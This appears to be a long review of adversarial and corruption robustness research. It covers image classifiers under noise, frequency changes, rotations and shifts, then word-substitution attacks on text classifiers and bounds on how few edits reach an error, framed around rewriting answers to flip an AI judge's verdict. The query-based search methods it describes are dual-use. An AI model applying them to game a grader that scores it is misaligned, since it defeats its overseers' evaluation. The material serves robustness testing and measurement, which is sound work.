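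### Why noise training sometimes fails

Training on random noise also had mixed results, and Kireev and colleagues found a reason in the geometry of noise. By the $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ rule, nearly all noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about the same distance, 2.77. A network trained only on noisy pictures therefore learns to do well on a thin shell at that distance around each clean picture, and nothing in the training forces it to do well inside the shell. Kireev and colleagues found that the loss was lowest near the noise strength used in training and higher for both weaker and stronger noise.

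Adversarial training did not have this problem because it searches the whole ball around a picture. The ball can be tiny. For CIFAR-10, the best limit on a perturbation's total length was 0.1, although the benchmark's corruptions are typically more than ten times as long.

Mixing clean pictures into the training mostly solves the problem. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 80.5% with noise on every training picture and 85.0% with noise on half of them. On the ImageNet subset, accuracy was 46.7% with noise on every picture, slightly worse than with no noise, and 55.2% with noise on half. These figures overstate the benefit of noise training a little, because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues used the half-and-half mixture with strong noise and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4%. With the noise corruptions excluded from the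 benchmark, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with something closer to an attack. They trained a second network to generate noise that fooled the classifier as often as possible, but it had to draw each pixel's noise independently, so it couldn't tailor a pattern to a particular image. The learned noise changed an ordinary network's label at a typical length of 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise. A classifier trained jointly with the noise generator reached 51.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C and kept its accuracy on clean images.

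So training against a search can greatly improve corruption robustness on full ImageNet, where standard adversarial training had reduced it. The results differ because the two attacks allow different perturbations. The standard attack can coordinate changes to thousands of pixels within a narrow limit, and training a model to resist it substantially lowers accuracy on clean images. The restricted attack can make large changes but can't coordinate them, and much of the noise that cameras produce is also uncoordinated.

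### Image frequency

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, proposed an explanation based on frequency for the pattern in these experiments of gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. A picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry gradual changes, such as a sky that gets paler toward the horizon. High frequencies are narrow waves that carry fine detail, such as fur or grain.

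Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it alters a photograph's high frequencies proportionally more than its low ones. Blur also alters the high frequencies, by removing fine detail, while fog and contrast loss mainly alter the low ones. If adversarial training and noise training both make a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad structure, the network should handle noise and blur better but fog and contrast loss worse.

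Yin and colleagues tested this by adding single waves of equal strength to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both noise training and adversarial training made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. On images with noise confined to a band of low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the networks trained in those two ways.

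They then produced the same trade-off without noise training or adversarial training, by training a network with a filter at its input that removes high frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast loss. This is fairly strong evidence for the frequency account, because the filter changes little except which frequencies the network can use.

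However, this account did not lead to a working training method for fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, but that ignoring broad structure would lose too much of the information in a photograph. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on training for corruption robustness, notes that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several explanations based on what a network relies on.

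The adversarial changes that a search finds for an ordinary network lean toward high frequencies, but the network was fragile at nearly every frequency. Several failed defenses tried to filter out the high frequencies, for example with JPEG compression. An attacker facing such a filter can search among the frequencies that remain, and Yin and colleagues expect that search to succeed easily.

### What an average score conceals

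Adversarial training can appear to improve or reduce corruption robustness depending on how the results are averaged, even for a single network and a single benchmark. In tests by Yin and colleagues, an adversarially trained network had an average accuracy of 81% on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 77% for an ordinary network. But its mean corruption error, calculated here relative to the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's, was 108, which is worse than the ordinary network's 100.

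Two of the corruptions show how this happens. The error rate fell from 43.2% to 19.8% on glass blur but rose from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightness changes. In plain accuracy, the 23-point gain on glass blur far outweighs the 8-point loss on brightness. In the ratios, the loss outweighs the gain, because glass blur errors fall to 0.46 times their former number while brightness errors rise to 2.6 times theirs. Both formulas are valid, but plain accuracy is based on the number of mistakes, while the ratios give a doubling of a rare mistake the same weight as a doubling of a common one.

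A benchmark can also give too much weight to one family of corruptions. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how far training on each ImageNet-C corruption protects a network against each of the others. By this measure, noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped heavily. They also examined four networks that other researchers had made robust to ImageNet-C. On the benchmark's scale, these networks' errors were 10 to 22 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's on noise, blur and pixelation, but only 5 to 10 points lower on the remaining corruptions.

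The same paper added two corruptions that did not overlap with any in the benchmark: a plain border around the picture and a plain square somewhere inside it. Three of the four "robust" networks did worse on both than an ordinary ResNet-50. A network's robustness to one corruption, such as noise or fog, can therefore rise while its robustness to another, such as a square patch, falls. This means corruption robustness is not a single trait that could have a single link to adversarial robustness.

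### The floor effect

Comparing many trained networks avoids the quirks of any one training run, but ordinary networks score about zero under a strong attack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, whatever their accuracy on corrupted images. If every adversarial score is zero, the correlation between the two kinds of robustness can't be calculated, because the adversarial scores don't vary.

Adding a few robust networks makes the calculation possible without making it informative. Suppose that $n$ networks have various corruption scores, that all but one of them have an adversarial score of zero, and that the exception scores $a$. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which the exception's corruption score lies above the average for all $n$. The correlation between the two scores then works out to

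$$r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The correlation does not depend on $a$ or on the order of the other networks. With 50 networks, and an exception one standard deviation below average on corruption, it is $-1/7$, or about $-0.14$. This value reflects only the position of the exception. Reporting it as a weak negative link between the two kinds of robustness would be misleading, because it gives no information about the other 49 networks, which might differ a great deal in how far away their nearest errors are.

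Networks without adversarial training differ in adversarial robustness when the attack is small enough. Rusak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one brightness step. The ordinary network classified 18.1% of the pictures correctly, the noise-trained one 28.1%, and an adversarially trained one 58.5%. Noise training therefore moved errors slightly further from the clean pictures, but this improvement would probably have been undetectable at the usual attack limit.

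### Hundreds of finished networks

Another way to avoid the floor is to compare networks that all have some adversarial robustness. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this with 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained. It measured each network's adversarial robustness on ordinary test pictures and its accuracy on pictures that differ from the training data, including the 15 standard corruptions and several photo collections from other sources.

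Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between the two kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. A floor effect can't explain this, since the adversarial scores in their published sample of CIFAR-10 networks run from 43% to 71%. Their explanation is that training methods differ in how much accuracy on clean pictures they lose in exchange for adversarial robustness, so two networks that resist attacks equally well may differ considerably on corrupted pictures. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data much better than adversarial robustness did. For most types of shift, a linear fit to clean accuracy accounted for more than 90% of the variation, although the fit was poorer for noise, fog and contrast.

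Two networks that led on corruption robustness had almost no adversarial robustness. CARD-Deck, then first on a public leaderboard for corruption robustness, had an average accuracy of 83.5% on the shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.0% under attack. By comparison, the network with the best adversarial score in the sample had 76.0% on the shifted pictures and 70.7% under attack. PLAT, the other corruption leader, scored 80.3% on the shifted pictures and 0.1% under attack, even though it came from Kireev and colleagues' work on adversarial training. Their methods use very small perturbations, which help against corruption but offer almost no defense against attacks of the size that Li and colleagues tested.

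Adversarial robustness also consists of separate traits. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, resistance to small changes in each pixel predicted well how a network resisted larger per-pixel changes and attacks limited by the overall size of the change. It barely correlated with resistance to an attack that shifts pixels' positions slightly. Adversarial training, like training on corruptions, mostly protects against changes similar to those used in training.

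Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested 118 image classifiers with many designs and training methods. They limited their attack to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 brightness step per pixel because, they say, they wanted a wide spread of scores instead of all zeros. They compared the results with each network's average score on a group of engineering tests that use distorted pictures, such as ones with reduced contrast, and other unfamiliar data.

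The link was still weak. The average engineering score accounted for at most 27% of the variation in adversarial robustness, a correlation of about 0.52. At the largest of the three limits, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Some of the 27% may reflect general competence, because a network that often mislabels clean pictures will do badly on both kinds of test. The sample contains only classifiers that sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it can't show how strong the link is in vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text.

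Individual results again varied widely around the average, with some engineering tests having a strong positive correlation with adversarial robustness and others a strong negative one. Tests of whether a network labels an object by its shape or its texture were among the best predictors. These tests use images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks that went by shape tended to resist attacks better.

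## Rotations and shifts: an image test with a small set of natural changes

Most of the adversarial tests described so far follow a network's gradients and change thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts. Someone rewriting an answer to change an AI judge's verdict has to produce text that reads normally, and may have no access to gradients but be able to submit several versions and compare the verdicts. In the closest image counterpart, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) fooled classifiers just by turning pictures slightly and shifting them.

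Three numbers define each change: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They filled the gaps at the edges with black. These changes look natural because people often take slightly crooked, off-center photographs. But even a small rotation changes many pixel values by a lot, so most of these images fall outside the perturbation sets of the pixel-level tests.

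Because these changes have only three parameters, a tester can also try nearly all of them. Testing a fine grid of settings therefore gives a close estimate of the true adversarial robustness, whereas searches over pixel-level changes give only an upper bound. Tests that need less computation can then be compared with this estimate.

The test still depends on the right answer staying the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which tests vision-language models with similar changes, warns that turning or shifting a picture can change the right answer to a question about where things are. A 30-degree tilt doesn't change a label such as "frog" or "truck", though.

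### Four tests on the same changes

Engstrom and colleagues tested the same networks in four ways:

- The random test applies one randomly chosen rotation and shift to each picture.
- The worst-of-10 test draws ten random settings for each picture and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The gradient test runs a gradient-based search for 200 steps from a random setting, adjusting only the angle and the two shifts.
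- The grid test tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, or 775 settings, and counts a failure if any of them produces a wrong label.

Only the gradient test needs access to the inside of the network. The others need only its outputs. Networks with ordinary training had the following accuracies:

| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 92.6% | 76.0% |
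| One random change | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A single random change often makes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify a picture, whereas the small random pixel changes in earlier sections rarely did. Even so, the random test greatly overstates how well the network does in the worst case. The network is right on 61% of randomly changed pictures, but it is right under every change in the grid for fewer than 3% of pictures.

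Testing rotations and shifts separately would also have missed much of the problem. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.2% under the worst shift alone and 24.7% under the worst rotation alone, but only 2.8% under the worst combination of the two.

The networks fail even when turning a picture pushes none of it out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues put a black margin around every picture so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the padded pictures. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

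The grid of 775 settings misses some failures, but not many. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared it with a grid of 7,500 settings. For three CIFAR-10 networks that they had trained to resist rotations and shifts, accuracy was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower on the finer grid.

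These networks are old, but newer ones have a similar gap. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested shifts without rotation by moving a cropping window across a slightly larger photograph, which leaves no black edges. They measured how often the label changed, whether or not the original label was correct. At a shift size of nine pixels, a random shift changed ResNet-50's label 8.4% of the time, and at least one shift changed it for 30.2% of pictures. The figures were 4.1% and 15.8% for DINOv2, a much more accurate network trained on a huge collection of photographs, and 3.7% and 14.4% for ConvNeXt-L, another newer network. Both rates were about half as high for the newer networks, but for all three networks the worst-case rate was nearly four times the random one.

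How often a change matters also depends on what the model outputs. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 to find the most similar picture to a given one among 1,300 of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change the result for 38% of pictures, but it could change the label for fewer than 7%.

### Why the gradient search failed

The gradient search took 200 steps and did no better than a single random change. It did not lower the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, which was 66.0% on clean pictures and 66.1% under the attack.

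Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against the angle and the shift for a few pictures and found many low hills. A gradient search climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, even if there is a much higher one a few degrees away. The plots for handwritten digits had fewer hills but large flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so a picture can be labeled correctly at one angle, mislabeled at a slightly larger one and labeled correctly again beyond that.

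Pixel-level searches rarely have this trouble. Earlier researchers had found that they reach a similarly high loss from almost any starting point. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks in the loss are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because the search has so few parameters. This is plausible, because a search that can alter thousands of pixels independently will usually find some change that still increases the loss, while a search with three parameters soon runs out of changes to try. Distance probably matters too, since a rotation of 20 degrees changes a picture so much that the slope at the starting angle gives little information about the loss at the end.

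Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in a test of an aircraft landing system. In this system, a neural network finds the corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric program uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. A gradient search did no better than random sampling when only the camera's tilt varied, and did worse when contrast varied as well.

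A search that used only the system's outputs was much more effective. It divided the range of settings into boxes and kept splitting the boxes that could still contain the worst case. With tilts of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, it raised the median position error above 1,000 meters within two seconds per image, while the gradient search stopped making progress at around 500 meters.

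A search may therefore fail because it is the wrong kind of search, even if it uses more information about the model. A tester who relied on gradients alone would have put the CIFAR-10 network's adversarial robustness at 62.7%, more than twenty times the figure from the grid search.

### How much ten random draws can reveal

The worst-of-10 test is cheap and needs no gradients, so it is a natural choice for models of any kind. What it finds depends on how failures are spread over the items. Suppose that item $i$ fails a random change with probability $p_i$, and let $p$ be the average of these probabilities. The item survives $k$ independent draws with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The expected share of items that fail at least once is therefore

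$$W_k = 1 - \mathrm{E}\left[(1-p_i)^k\right],$$

where $\mathrm{E}$ means the average over all items.

If every item either always fails or never fails, extra draws reveal nothing new, and $W_k = p$. No other pattern gives a lower figure, because $(1-p_i)^k$ can't exceed $1-p_i$. If every item is equally fragile, $W_k = 1-(1-p)^k$. No other pattern gives a higher figure, because the curve $(1-x)^k$ bends upward, so its average over unequal values of $x$ is at least its value at their average (Jensen's inequality). Together,

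$$p \;\le\; W_k \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^k.$$

On CIFAR-10, $p$ is 0.391 in the random test. If all pictures were equally likely to fail, accuracy after ten draws would be $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%. If each picture either always failed or never failed, accuracy would stay at 60.9%. The observed accuracy was 20.1%, so failures cluster on some pictures. The clustering is stronger on ImageNet, where accuracy would be 1.0% if all pictures were equally likely to fail, but was 47.8%.

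This is partly expected, because a network that mislabels an upright picture will probably mislabel it when it is tilted. But if the pictures mislabeled when clean failed every time and all the others were equally fragile, only about 1.4% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 12% on ImageNet would be labeled correctly in all ten draws, still far below the observed figures. So even among the pictures a network normally gets right, some must be much more fragile than others. Engstrom and colleagues also counted the failing grid settings for each picture. Most pictures failed on only a few settings, but a sizable minority failed on 20% or more.

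A tester can measure this clustering with only two draws per item, because for $k=2$ the gap between the upper bound and $W_2$ equals the variance of the $p_i$.

As $k$ grows, $W_k$ approaches the share of items with any chance of failing, but it can do so very slowly. An item that fails on 5% of changes passes all ten draws 60% of the time. An item that fails on one of the 775 grid settings passes all ten draws from the grid almost 99% of the time, and it takes about 2,300 draws to have a 95% chance of hitting that setting.

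Testers therefore can't extrapolate the worst case from a handful of random changes. Two models could differ only on 30% of the items, where the first never fails and the second fails on one change in a thousand. Their average failure rates would differ by 0.03 percentage points and their worst-of-10 failure rates by 0.3 points, too little to notice in a test of a few hundred items. But their worst-case failure rates would differ by 30 points. The same arithmetic applies to random rewrites shown to an AI judge.

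### Training and voting

Engstrom and colleagues tried two ways of training networks to withstand rotations and shifts. Data augmentation applies one random change to each training picture every time it is used. Worst-of-10 training draws ten such changes, computes the network's loss on each and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower.

They also tried voting, which needs no new training. The program makes several randomly rotated and shifted copies of the input image, labels each copy and returns the most common label.

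| Training | Clean | One random change | Grid | Grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |

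On ImageNet, augmentation improved accuracy on random changes by five points but on the grid by only 1.5. A developer who tested the network only on random changes would have seen solid progress, although worst-case accuracy had barely improved. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of augmentation, because augmentation also lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and any picture the network gets wrong when clean also counts as a failure on the grid. Grid accuracy as a share of clean accuracy rose from 41% to 50% with augmentation, and to 69% with worst-of-10 training, which did not reduce clean accuracy.

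On CIFAR-10, augmentation raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. By contrast, training on random pixel noise gives almost no protection against the usual pixel-level attack. A likely reason is that random draws over a long training run can cover a three-parameter set fairly well, but not a set with thousands of dimensions. This doesn't explain, however, why augmentation helped so much less on ImageNet, where the set also has three parameters.

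Yang and colleagues improved augmentation by penalizing the network whenever its output for a changed picture differed from its output for the original. With one random change per picture, the penalty raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.3% to 73.5%. Worst-of-10 training reached 71.2% without the penalty and 77.5% with it. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 20 added almost nothing.

The best result, 78.9%, came from training with both a penalty of this kind and a short gradient search. Gradient search can thus be useful in training even though it is a poor test. One network was 89.9% accurate under the gradient attack but 69.7% accurate on the grid.

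Voting added 3.7 points to the best ImageNet figure. It should work well when the failing settings are isolated, because most copies then land on safe settings nearby, but it can't help much when a picture fails across a wide range of settings. With an ordinary network, voting cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 80.4%, and on handwritten digits it made grid accuracy worse.

Pixel-level adversarial training helped little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy only from 2.8% to 6.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 12 points. On handwritten digits, it lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel-level changes with rotations and shifts, the accuracy losses roughly added up. They concluded that robustness to one family of changes is largely unrelated to robustness to the other.

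A designer can also build resistance to shifts into the network. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests such designs with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave the frame on one side reappear on the other. The worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction cut the accuracy of two ordinary networks by a relative 25% and 14%, and the accuracy of the redesigned versions by 2% or less.

But this protection may not extend beyond the changes it was built for. Shifman and Weiss tested an earlier network whose design guarantees the same output after any cyclic shift. When they instead moved the cropping window, which brought a new strip of the scene into view, a nine-pixel shift could still change the label for 12% of pictures.

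### Allowing a small share of failures

Many users don't need a model to survive every possible change. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a standard between the average and the worst case, called probabilistic robustness. The tester picks a tolerance $\rho$, such as 0.01, and counts an item as a success if the model is right on all but a fraction $\rho$ of the allowed changes. In the notation of the worst-of-$k$ formula, the score is

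$$\text{the share of items with } p_i \le \rho.$$

At $\rho = 0$, this is the worst-case standard, apart from failures so rare that random draws hit them with probability zero.

Tolerating failure on even a tiny fraction of changes makes the task much easier in high dimensions. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and the allowed changes are all moves of length up to $\epsilon$. In $d$ dimensions, a picture must be at least $\epsilon$ from the boundary to keep its label under every change, but only about $2.33\,\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ away to keep it under 99% of them. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 4% of $\epsilon$. In a simple model with two bell-shaped clusters of data, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy a linear classifier loses by being probabilistically robust shrinks toward zero as dimensions are added when the tolerance is fixed above zero,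 but remains when the tolerance is zero.

Their training method draws random changes and concentrates on the worst few percent of them. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a probabilistic robustness of 88.55% at $\rho = 0.01$, but a gradient-based search cut its accuracy to 0.71%. An adversarially trained network had a lower probabilistic robustness (82.3%) but still had 47.1% accuracy under the search.

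In the PRBench tests described earlier, Zhang and colleagues ranked the two approaches in the opposite order at the same tolerance, with 98.0% for adversarial training and 92.6% for the method of Robey and colleagues. Much of the disagreement arises because PRBench leaves out pictures that a network mislabels even when they are unaltered. Over the whole test set, the figures become roughly 82% and 83%.

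Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, make a similar compromise from the other direction. Their method searches for harmful changes, as adversarial training does, but gives the most extreme ones less weight, so that training the network to withstand rare cases doesn't reduce its performance elsewhere too much. They report consistent gains in average accuracy under random changes.

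Measuring probabilistic robustness takes more draws than you might expect from the definition. With 100 draws per item and a tolerance of 1%, an item passes if it fails on at most one draw. An item with a true failure rate of 2% will still pass about 40% of the time.

The tolerance limits an attacker who tries changes at random. If $p_i \le \rho$, the chance of finding a failure in $k$ random draws is at most $1-(1-\rho)^k$. At $\rho = 0.01$, that is 9.6% for ten draws and 63% for a hundred. This may be good enough for a camera occasionally tilted by the wind, but it doesn't limit a search that uses the model's outputs to choose what to try next.

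## What changes when the input is text and the change is a rewrite

The geometric account of the image results depends on four assumptions: an input can change by arbitrarily small amounts, two inputs a short distance apart deserve the same label, random noise acts independently in every dimension, and a search can follow gradients. None of these fully holds for text. A version of the geometric argument still works with words in place of pixels, but it doesn't show whether the nearby misclassified texts mean the same as the original.

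### The image assumptions applied to text

Text can't be changed as finely as an image. A search can brighten a pixel by 1/255, but the nearest alternatives to the word "film" are other whole words. To search in smaller steps, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, represented each input as a list of numbers, searched among nearby lists and turned the results back into text. The numbers can change by any amount, but the resulting text still differs by whole words.

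The number of words a rewrite changes is a poor guide to whether it changes the meaning. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after every pixel has moved by eight brightness steps, but changing a single word can reverse what a sentence says. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the example of comparing someone to a winter's day instead of a summer's day. Conversely, the paraphrase of the bread answer in the first section has a different word in almost every position and means the same thing.

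Text also has no natural equivalent of Gaussian noise, since random noise only makes a picture grainy, while random words make nonsense. Testers therefore tend to ask a language model for paraphrases, so their "random" rewrites are the ones that model tends to write, which may be a narrow and easy sample. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models answered exam questions that had been reworded or otherwise altered. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful type of machine paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only 0.38 percentage points, while the most harmful word-level change (extra spaces) lowered it by 6.49. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrasing model may make questions easier by standardizing the language. Paraphrase did not have such a small effect on every model, however. GPT-5, run with minimal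 reasoning, lost 5.66 points.

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, so it has gradients. But the direction that raises the error rarely leads to an actual word, and someone who can only submit text to a judge can't compute gradients. These obstacles protect the judge very little. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a search that uses only the model's outputs. It keeps a population of altered texts and combines those that come closest to changing the label into new ones. A simpler search that Morris and colleagues tested swaps the most influential words for synonyms, one at a time. For single sentences from film reviews, it queried the model only 27 to 77 times on average, depending on which swaps they allowed.

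### How many words away is an error?

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a discrete counterpart of the geometric argument. If an input has $n$ independent parts and a classifier's error rate isn't negligible, changing roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of them is enough to turn a typical input into one the classifier gets wrong. McDiarmid's inequality, one of the tools in their paper, gives a short derivation with explicit numbers.

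Suppose a text has $n$ word positions, each filled independently from its own distribution. Let $E$ be the error set, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a random text falls in it. For any text $x$, let $f(x)$ be the smallest number of word changes needed to reach $E$, so $f(x)=0$ exactly when $x$ is in $E$. Changing one word of $x$ can't change $f$ by more than 1, because one more edit can undo the change.

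McDiarmid's inequality covers every function with that property. If $a$ is the average of $f$ over random texts, then for any $b \ge 0$,

$$\Pr[f(x) \le a - b] \le e^{-2b^2/n}.$$

Now set $b = a$. The left side becomes the probability that $f(x) \le 0$, which is $\mu$. So $\mu \le e^{-2a^2/n}$, and solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le \sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/\mu)}{2}}.$$

For 400-word texts and a judge that is wrong on only 1% of random texts, the bound is $\sqrt{400 \times 4.6/2}$, or about 30, since $\ln 100$ is about 4.6. The average text is therefore at most about 30 word edits from an error, under 8% of its length. By a related inequality in the same paper, at least 99% of texts are within 61 edits of an error.

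As with Gaussian noise, lowering the error rate adds little distance. At one error in a million, the bound rises only from 30 edits to 53. Longer texts are more exposed relative to their length. The bound is about 10 edits for a 40-word text, or a quarter of the text, and 96 edits for a 4,000-word text, or 2.4%.

The bound is fairly tight for a judge that adds up many small cues. Suppose each of the 400 words is favorable or unfavorable with equal probability, and the judge errs when at least 224 are favorable. The judge then errs slightly less than 1% of the time. A typical text has 200 favorable words, so it is 24 edits away from an error. For other judges, errors can be much closer than the bound. If a judge errs whenever one particular position holds one particular word, every text is at most one edit from an error.

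*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, in the same setting of independent parts, an attacker can also find these errors in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with $n$, provided the error rate isn't vanishingly small.

### Why thirty edits do not settle the case

Words in a real text depend on each other, and this dependence can break the bound completely. Suppose that 1% of the answers sent to a judge are entirely in French, and that the judge errs on all entirely French answers and no others. Its error rate is 1%, but it would take nearly 400 word edits to turn a 400-word English answer into one that the judge gets wrong. Words in ordinary English prose constrain each other less than in this example, but how much less has to be measured. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open the corresponding question about photographs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues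 later found a similar theorem uninformative on the image collections they measured.

The other gap concerns what counts as an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an error when the classifier's output for a changed input differs from the correct output for that changed input. Thirty edits might turn a correct explanation of why bread rises into an incorrect one that the judge still marks correct. This is an error by their definition, even though the judge's verdict stayed the same and the edited text is a different answer rather than a rewrite of the original.

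Counting changes of verdict instead doesn't help, because even a perfect judge should change its verdict when edits turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. If half the answers it sees are correct, the set of texts it marks "incorrect" has probability 0.5, and the bound puts the average text within 12 edits of that set.

The bound does apply to rewrites if the tester builds sameness of meaning into the set. Suppose that 50 words of an answer each have a few synonyms, that every combination of choices leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and that a random rewrite makes each choice independently. If the judge's verdict differs from its verdict on the original for 1% of these rewrites, then the average random rewrite is at most $\sqrt{50 \times 4.6/2}$, or about 11, swaps from a change of verdict. (As in the Gaussian case, this describes a typical random rewrite. The original wording could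 be further away.)

The independence assumption now holds because the tester enforces it. The argument depends instead on the claim that *every* combination of word choices keeps the original meaning. With three options for each of 50 words, there are more than $10^{23}$ combinations, too many to check, and a search can select the one that strays furthest from that meaning.

### Searches that drift in meaning

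Early research on attacking text classifiers ran into this problem. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known searches, GeneticAttack (the population search from 2018) and TextFooler, which uses the simpler word-by-word method. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. The classifiers, which sorted reviews into positive and negative, are far weaker than a current AI judge, so the success rates are out of date, but the lesson about measurement still applies.

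One review praised a film's makers for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, although most readers would also call the new sentence negative.

To see how common such cases were, Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Half of TextFooler's rewrites and about a third of GeneticAttack's also had more errors than the originals when run through a grammar checker. *Elephant in the Room*, also from 2020, reported that most of the attacks it compared fooled the classifiers, but that their rewrites were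 often unnatural and often no longer fitted the original label.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its rules. A replacement word had to be much closer to the original by an automatic measure of similarity, so did the whole sentence, and the grammar checker had to find no new errors. The effect on BERT, an early language model trained here as a classifier, was drastic:

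| Texts | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The rules affected the success rate far more than the search method did. On the film-review sentences, replacing TextFooler's search with GeneticAttack's under the strict rules raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and took more than 4,000 queries per text instead of 27. Most of the drop in success came from the limit on individual words. Removing that limit while keeping the other rules raised success to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Someone comparing two published success rates could easily have mistaken the effect of looser rules for a better attack.

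The strict figures don't measure the classifier's true adversarial robustness, though, because the strict rules allow only swaps between near-synonyms, which leaves out most ways of rewriting a sentence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded also exposed clear errors by the classifier. For example, replacing "film" with "films" in a sentence advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

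### What audits of rewrites have found

Recent tests use language models to produce the rewrites, and language models preserve meaning much better than a table of synonyms does. Several groups have measured how much better, but they define "same meaning" differently, which affects their results a good deal.

Romanou and colleagues count a changed question as equivalent if the correct answer is the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. Defining equivalence by the task is sensible for judges too, because a paraphrase that keeps the facts can still deserve a different score for style, and a typo matters if the judge is grading spelling.

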